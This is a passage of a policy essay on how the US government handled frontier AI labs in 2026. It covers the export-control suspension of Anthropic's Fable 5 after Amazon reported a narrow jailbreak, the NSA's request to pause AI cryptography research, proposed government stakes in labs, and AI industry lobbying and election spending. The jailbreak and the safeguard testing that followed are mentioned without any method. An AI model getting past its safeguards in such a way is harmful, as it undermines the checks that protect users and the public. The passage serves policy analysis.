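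Accounts of June 12 differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that officials then acted reluctantly. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came unexpectedly, with a 90-minute deadline. The formal letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

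Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for particular exports. He cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds little precedent for using either authority this way. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Since 2009 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over such access, which suggests it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

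Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the letter gave no details of the danger and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, suspending access to Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

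Officials had a better case than that suggests. Anthropic itself said that the model underneath Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell without safeguards and that no safeguard was perfect. When outsiders get through a small gap in the safeguards within days, it is reasonable to wonder whether someone will find a larger one. That is a reason to test quickly and perhaps to pause sales, but a poor reason not to tell the company what the evidence is.

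Legislators did not know the reasons for the order either, and four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for its legal basis, the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting it. Their letter, posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice rules in the 2018 law. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He would not confirm Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, and when members asked who had done one, he pointed to CAISI.

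### How it ended, and what Anthropic gave

On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations on a list use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

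Lutnick's letter of June 30 records Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal, and that the exact terms of the commitments remain secret.

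Anthropic published its own, longer list. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But Anthropic had little bargaining power while its best products were off the market, and Congress had not voted to ask any lab for computing power.

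OpenAI did not need a letter of its own. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to an administration official, any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Labs may still decline to join the voluntary framework, much as Qwest could decline to help the NSA, but they have now seen what officials can do to a product they dislike.

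### The cloud companies' part

Amazon, which makes its own AI models, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold access to Anthropic's models and had early use of Mythos. Few outsiders are as well placed to find a weakness in a lab's safeguards. Although its investment gave it a financial reason to keep quiet about the weakness it found, Amazon reported it. Defenders of mixed arrangements hope for this kind of check.

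A smaller security firm with an equally good report would not have had its chief executive on a call with the White House that week. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials, saying only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Rivals or customers who wanted to know whether Amazon had described the problem fairly had to rely on Anthropic's summary and an expert Anthropic had chosen.

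Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now helping Anthropic write a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores a technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on such a scale, at least by Anthropic's account. A published scale would make it harder for officials to act on a vague alarm. But all three cloud companies sell Anthropic's models and compete with them, so they would be helping to set the standard the government might use to withdraw a partner's or a rival's product.

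### Whether officials used their knowledge as a check

Government testers had already examined Fable 5 when Amazon made its discovery, but the discovery still surprised officials. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before the launch, and that none found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

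It was more useful afterwards, when CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, so Lutnick did not have to decide whether to believe Amazon or Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the testers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This fits poorly with Kessler's testimony that the department's risk assessments came from CAISI. Perhaps its staff thought the safeguards were excellent but the model was so capable that even a small gap mattered. Without seeing the assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether technical staff gave officials grounds for the order or officials had already decided on it.

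The NSA's position is harder to defend. Under the June order, its director decides which models are covered. The agency reportedly uses Mythos for its own operations, and The Washington Post reported that it was pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. An agency that breaks into foreign networks gains from having a capable model that others lack. Its worries about Mythos may have been sincere, and it probably understands the danger better than any other part of the government, but a regulator with such a competing interest needs outside oversight.

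The Fable 5 case may not be the only one. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on December 6 that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime". He called the government's approach smart and proactive, but did not name the models or give the reasons. A lab whose model is rejected or pulled back has little incentive to disclose it, because doing so would draw attention to a dangerous product and annoy the officials who will review its next one. Without that disclosure, its competitors cannot find out whether officials held them to the same standard.

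### The request to pause cryptography research

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google shared their next discoveries privately with the NSA and CAISI, VandeHei reported. Over the summer and autumn, the labs told the agencies that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

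The public first heard of this on December 2, in two government notices that were hard to reconcile, both quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

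The next day The New York Times reported that in recent weeks the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied the request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied.

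Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to them by the middle of 2027. The statement does not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But the companies have restricted access to the findings, have not named the affected algorithms, and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

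On the public record, the labs defended the research and accepted most of the secrecy. On December 7, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was still considering limits.

Secrecy has a stronger justification here than in the Fable 5 case. Anyone who learned the method could attack systems that will take years to replace, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work from the labs. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could use the weaknesses itself. Its public advice to move quickly to the new standards suggests that this is not its aim, because it could no longer use the weaknesses to read any system that moves.

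When officials make a request privately, courts still have no order to review, as Michaels observed of the surveillance partnerships. Officials who want a model can ask another lab if one refuses, but a request to stop research can fail if even one lab, university or Chinese laboratory carries on. The NSA faced this problem in the early 1980s, when it persuaded some American academics to submit cryptography papers for voluntary review before publication. The academics could ignore its comments and publish, and they did not need the agency's goodwill to release their next paper.

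## Government shareholdings in technology companies and AI labs, 2025 and 2026

On June 5, 2026, a week before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market, President Trump said that the government might become a part-owner of the leading AI labs. His administration had already taken stakes in many other companies. Jonathan Hillman's team at the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025, according to a CFR podcast from that summer, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and a federal development bank had made the deals separately, in fields such as rare earths, chips and quantum computing.

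### What shares give a government

An ordinary share gives its owner part of any dividend and usually one vote on matters such as electing directors or approving a merger. Executives, supervised by the board, decide whether to release a model or accept a Pentagon contract, and shareholders don't vote on those decisions.

A government that wants a say in such decisions needs more than ordinary shares. It can ask for a seat on the board, whose members see confidential papers, or for a contractual right to information. It can also ask for a golden share, a single share that lets its owner block specified decisions. Britain popularized golden shares in the 1980s, when it privatized companies such as Rolls-Royce but wanted to keep foreign buyers from taking them over. Many deals also include warrants, which let the holder buy more shares later at a fixed price.

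### Intel, MP Materials and US Steel

The US government paid for its stake in the chipmaker Intel with money it had already promised the company. Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and the rest from a program to make secure chips for the military. The government got no board seat and no special right to information. It also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the resulting profits, so it lost some of its power over Intel when it became a shareholder.

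The US government agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote its Intel shares as the company's board recommends. This makes the board harder to defeat, because if every shareholder votes and the government backs the board, opponents need more than 55 percent of the remaining votes to win. Intel warned investors in a filing that the stake "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

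A month earlier, the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. Preferred stock usually carries few votes until its owner converts it into ordinary shares. If the Pentagon converted its stock and exercised its warrants, it could own about 15 percent of the company, more than any other shareholder. The Pentagon also promised MP a minimum price for its main product for ten years, a $150 million loan, and buyers for all the magnets from a new factory. These promises probably give the Pentagon more influence than its shares do, because MP's business now depends on them.

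US Steel gave the government a golden share in June 2025 to win approval for its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president block plans to close certain plants, move production or jobs abroad, cut promised investment or move the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. The company's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that the president would use the golden share to prevent it, and the company dropped the plan.

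| | Intel | MP Materials | US Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share | $400 million | Nothing |
| Size | 9.9 percent | About 15 percent after conversion and warrants | One share |
| Votes and board seats | Votes with the board on most matters; no seat | Few votes before conversion | Government appoints one director |
| Vetoes | None | None in the announced terms | Plant closures, moving jobs abroad, and others |
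| Added terms | Warrant for 5 percent more if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories | Price floor, loan, guaranteed sales | None of the profits |

The free share gave officials more formal control than the $8.9 billion stake. A government that mainly wants to direct a lab would therefore gain little by buying a large block of ordinary stock.

### The proposals for AI labs

In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. His order did not mention AI, and no fund exists yet. By June 2026, OpenAI had been discussing a government stake with the White House for over a year. In an April 2026 policy paper, it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and companies using AI, and could pay its returns to American households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes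 a version in which OpenAI would donate the shares.

Trump gave no terms in his June 5 statement. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," and links the idea to growing anger at AI companies among Trump's own voters. Anthropic was not taking part in the talks at that point, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), although it had supported national wealth funds in its own policy work.

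Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 18 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The tax would apply to AI businesses, including data centers as well as labs, with more than $200 million in gross receipts, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. A company like Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm it. The commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

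Inside the administration, Lutnick reportedly favored a wealth fund too, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children (Fortune (2026)). Vice President JD Vance objected to Sanders's cash payments. He favored what he called "pre-distribution", which would give people "a seat at the bargaining table", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

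On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) describes Sam Altman's idea that all the leading labs would do the same. None of the others had agreed, according to Tom's Hardware. The report came days after OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who saw the offer as a "political move" to win favor with the administration.

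By early December, OpenAI's offer had not led to any announced transfer of shares. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because no existing program covers the labs as the CHIPS Act covered Intel. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act includes rules for government shareholdings. According to CFR, it would also retroactively approve the existing shareholdings. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and neither chamber has passed it.

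Bessent's idea has moved forward through private gifts, which give the government no shareholder votes. In November SpaceX (2026), which owns xAI, promised one share to every active Trump Account, and Elon Musk promised to match it. The company will issue new shares for its half, so existing shareholders bear part of the cost, and Musk must wait until June 2027 to give his half (Lin, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, 2026). Bessent also said that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large gift to the accounts, but he didn't name the founder or the amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026).

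### What 5 percent would buy

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 funding round valuation of $852 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Divided among the roughly 73 million Americans under 18, that would be a one-time payment of about $580 each.

The same article puts 5 percent of Anthropic at $48.25 billion in July. The company was valued at about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, which made 5 percent worth about $87.5 billion. By December 4 the shares had risen to about 45 percent above their offer price of $83, and 5 percent was worth roughly $108 billion.

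That money would buy very few votes. According to Fortune's October account of Anthropic's filing, a trust whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes. All the other shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent. If those votes were spread evenly across the other shares, the government's 5 percent would carry

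0.05 × 49.9 percent ≈ 2.5 percent of the votes.

Sanders's proposed stake of half the ordinary stock would carry about 25 percent of the votes, too little to block an ordinary resolution. The founders' special share can outvote all the other shares combined, so Sanders's commission would also need half of the founders' voting power or a change in the company's charter. A golden share covering model releases or surveillance contracts would give the government more influence over those decisions than $108 billion of ordinary stock would.

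### Owner, regulator and customer

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," Leddy quotes him as writing. The government can also decide when these companies may sell a model, as it did with Fable 5.

If the government had owned 5 percent of OpenAI when it shut off Fable 5, and enough of Anthropic's customers had moved to OpenAI to raise its value by 2 percent, the government's stake would have gained about $850 million. Officials might not have considered this, but Anthropic would have had good reason to ask whether the stake had influenced their decision.

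Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading labs would reduce the temptation to favor one of them, but it would not help open-source developers or new companies in which the government had no stake. Officials would also profit from protecting the whole group from a costly safety rule. David Sherman, a strategist at a decentralized computing company that would compete with the large providers, told Axios that a stake in OpenAI would amount to "a government stamp of approval".

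The amounts involved are small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. The government already benefits when companies are profitable, since it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, wrote on X, "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax creates less of a conflict of interest than shares do, because it applies to competitors at the same rate and has no share price for people to watch every day. The political rewards of a rising share price may tempt officials more than the money.

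Intel's experience suggests that this temptation is real. On the CFR podcast, the host Sebastian Mallaby cited a New York Times report that Lutnick had called technology leaders, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Lutnick's department also controls export licenses that many technology companies need, so a company would find such a call awkward to ignore. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent since the deal, far more than those of other chipmakers, though nobody can say how much of the rise came from official help.

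Government ownership therefore weakens one of the checks that partnership is supposed to provide. In the earlier strong-veto example, the state blocked 70 percent of the company's attempted abuses. If owning shares made officials lenient enough to block only half, the total risk would rise from 4.9 to 5.9 percent, above the 5 percent for a state-run project.

### Evidence from mixed companies

*Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (1989), by Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining, used 1983 figures to compare the profits and efficiency of the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States. Of these, 419 were private, 58 were state-owned and 23 had both private and state owners. After allowing for size, industry, country and other differences, Boardman and Vining found that state-owned and mixed companies did substantially worse than private ones. The mixed companies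 were no more profitable than the fully state-owned ones, and were less profitable on some measures. Boardman and Vining suspected that managers struggled to serve owners who wanted different things.

The study included only 23 mixed companies, and governments often buy into businesses that are already failing, which makes public ownership look worse than it is. Nandini Gupta (2005), however, found that state companies in India became more profitable and productive after the government sold minority stakes to private investors. We can't infer much from either study about a 5 percent stake in a fast-growing lab. Both also measured business performance, but a profitable company can still help officials spy on people.

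Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are better evidence about political power. Private shareholders owned both companies before 2008, but Congress had created them to support the mortgage market. The president appointed five directors at each, and each could borrow up to $2.25 billion from the Treasury. The law required them to tell investors that the government did not guarantee their bonds. Investors expected a rescue anyway, so they lent to them at low interest rates. Wayne Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, estimated in 2005 that homebuyers got only a small part of the benefit, about 0.07 percentage points off their mortgage rates, and that shareholders kept much of the rest.

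The companies' efforts to protect this advantage were a clear attempt at the kind of capture that concerns critics of public-private partnerships. They spent more than $150 million on lobbying in the decade before 2008. In 2006, Freddie Mac paid a $3.8 million fine, then the largest in the Federal Election Commission's history, for illegal fundraising that had often benefited members of the House committee overseeing it. The same year, Fannie Mae's regulator reported that the company's lobbyists had tried to obstruct its examination, in part by getting members of Congress to request an investigation of the regulator.

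When house prices collapsed, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and put in about $190 billion. The companies later paid the Treasury more than $300 billion, so taxpayers came out ahead in cash. Officials had presented the takeover as temporary, but the government still controlled both companies in 2025. It sold its last shares in General Motors much sooner, about five years after the 2008 crisis. It had put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker for a stake of roughly 60 percent and lost about $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

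A lab with the government as a shareholder could also look too important to fail. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were still burning large amounts of cash, and that a government with shares in them would have a direct incentive to rescue them. In late 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested government support and quickly retracted the idea, and Altman said that the market, not the government, should deal with the company if its bets went wrong. Mallaby thinks OpenAI's 5 percent offer was partly meant to reassure investors that Washington would direct business to the company. If he is right, OpenAI could get something like Fannie Mae's advantage without any promise from Congress.

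Hillman, who generally defends these investments, judges them by whether the industry is strategically important and whether private investors are unwilling to fund it. Frontier labs easily meet the first condition but not the second. Anthropic, for example, raised about $119.5 billion from its stock market debut and a private share sale in November 2026, according to EconoTimes.

### China's one-percent shares

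Chinese officials can use a tiny stake to steer a technology company. In 2021 a state-backed company partly owned by a fund under China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, reportedly for 2 million yuan, or about $300,000. It could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A similar fund had bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company, and received a board seat and a veto over certain content decisions. Chinese officials call these holdings special management shares. They work much like the US Steel golden share, but they also carry powers over what people can read and say.

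Chinese officials have considerable influence over companies in which the state owns no shares. Most large private companies have a Communist Party committee, whose members meet inside the company and report to the party. In November 2020, days after Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, they stopped his company Ant Group's stock market debut, which would have been the world's largest at the time. Since August 2023, many AI chatbots have had to pass a security assessment and have their algorithms registered before companies could offer them to the public. In 2025, the internet regulator told large companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. That year, reporters also learned that DeepSeek, a leading AI lab then controlled by its founder, was keeping some employees' passports to restrict their travel.

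The shares probably add less to this control than their fame suggests, because Chinese regulators can already remove content or close a service. A board seat mainly gives them early knowledge of a company's plans. Companies may also accept these shareholdings to show loyalty and avoid worse treatment, which is how some investors interpret OpenAI's offer to Washington.

Without owning shares in a lab, the US government has gained some similar powers, such as early access to models and the ability to stop their sale through private letters. But American companies can take the government to court, and Anthropic won one of its two cases over its exclusion by the Pentagon. If the government took a golden share in a lab, judges would find it harder to protect the company from a veto that its own charter allowed.

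### Return, control or neither

Sanders wants the public to have both money and power. He argues that AI companies trained their models on the work of millions of people, so the public should own half of what the companies built from it. In Newsday he says the public needs "a significant seat at the table" to protect ordinary people from serious harm. His commission would be a new check on company leaders, provided a president could not dismiss members who disagreed with him. The $1,000 payment he promises each American is harder to arrange. It assumes that the $7 trillion fund pays out 5 percent of its value each year, but labs that lose money pay no dividends. The fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash, and every sale would reduce its votes.

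DeHaven points out that Norway and Alaska built their wealth funds from oil that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take half of existing companies. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, rejected all public stakes in June 2026. That position avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a government both owns and regulates a company, but the public would have to rely on taxes for its share of the gains and on ordinary law for its influence.

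Ackerman would settle the conflict the opposite way, by having the government take full ownership of the companies. Private shareholders could no longer profit from government favors, and the government would have no reason to favor one lab's investors over another's. But he also objects to AI companies joining the security state, and full ownership would give that state the models and the engineers and leave no company able to refuse it. His plan would need strong protections for employees and legislators who objected.

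Altman has said that elected representatives must make the rules for AI, but the reports of his offer do not specify what voting rights the government would get. Giving the public non-voting shares could reduce the government's conflict of interest as both shareholder and regulator. Independent trustees could hold the same small percentage of every large lab, pay out the income by a fixed formula and keep their plans secret from regulators. Nobody could then use the shares to direct a lab, although officials would still know that a strict rule might lower the shares' value.

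Under Bessent's approach, the shares belong to the children rather than the government, but many families gain a direct interest in the companies' success. Parents who see a SpaceX share in a child's account could come to defend xAI, much as Bostrom hoped influential shareholders would defend an AGI company.

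## Lobbying and political spending by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Shares in children's accounts may one day win AI companies political support. Meanwhile, the companies seek influence as arms contractors did, through lobbyists, election money and jobs for former officials. Gordon Adams thought these methods had bound the Pentagon, Congress and the contractors into an "iron triangle". The frontier labs adopted the same methods within about three years, but they often use them against one another, and they need different things from the government.

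### What the labs spend on lobbyists

OpenAI had three federal lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. American companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. The earliest totals below for the labs come from PowerMap (2026), a website that compiles these filings. The later ones come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Raw Story.

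| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | Nearly $3 million | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $3.1 million | More than $3.5 million |
| Meta | $19.2 million | About $24 million | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |

Anthropic's 2023 figure is uncertain, because Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) dates the company's first lobbying to March 2024. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, spent about $9.4 million in the first half of 2026, much of it on matters other than AI. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, whose totals run higher than other counts.

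Many other companies now lobby on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26 percent of the total, lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2020.

Anthropic's filings suggest that it was lobbying to defend itself. Its spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to about $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among the subjects it raised with lawmakers. In the next quarter, Anthropic also lobbied on funding for the Genesis Mission, in which it is a partner. This is much closer to what arms contractors do, since a partner has an obvious interest in the program's budget.

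Lobbying reports leave out gifts such as the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to President Trump's political action committee, and the money that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pledged for the new White House ballroom. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that such spending brought the industry clear policy benefits. Officials nevertheless asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

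### The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress has passed few laws on AI, so states have written their own. A federal law can override state laws, which is called preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for preemption in its suggestions for the White House's AI plan. It proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and the labs that would also free the labs from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

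In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to do the same. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also opposed it because they did not want to give up their states' powers. Child safety groups feared that it would block laws protecting children online.

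Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the ban to federal broadband money and then offered to shorten it to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee accepted that compromise and backed out a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Cruz voted with the majority.

Republican leaders tried that autumn to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also directed two White House officials, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

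A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order left these laws in force unless a court struck them down. One of them, enacted by California in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat a lab as complying if it had a testing agreement with the federal government or had signed the European Union's code of practice. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought a similar bill, the RAISE Act, closer to California's law, and signed it about a week after Trump's order.

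In both requests, OpenAI offered to cooperate with federal officials instead of obeying state law. Such a deal would have weakened state governments, a check that neither partner controls, without giving the federal government any power to compel the labs. This supports the fusion view, although the requests mostly failed.

The companies did badly in the Senate by Robert Dahl's test of who usually wins, even though the president's party controlled both houses, but they did much better with the president. In November 2026, the industry's largest election group was still campaigning for a national law that would override state laws.

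### The money in the midterms

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and the Brockmans are also among its biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

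A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, part of the same network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. The network can still use Anthropic's gift for other expenses and save its other donors' money for campaigns.

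Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to its own super PACs, according to Issue One. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

By Sledge's count, Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million of that in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not get a member who wanted lighter AI rules.

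After that race the networks became much more careful. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. White (2026) describes this method in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* as a way to buy or reward loyalty and improve a group's win rate. The table shows some of the races that were in doubt, using Stan's figures for New York and South Carolina and White's for the others.

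| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
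| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |

Most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of them might have lost anyway. In a Times/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), less than half a percent of respondents named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. But association with the industry had become a liability in some places. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night.

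Election money can also influence legislators even when it is never spent against them. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) writes that cryptocurrency groups had much of their leverage in Congress because lawmakers feared them. Leading the Future copied their approach, but its results gave lawmakers less reason to be afraid. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

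Voters also have trouble tracing the money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Companies on opposite sides

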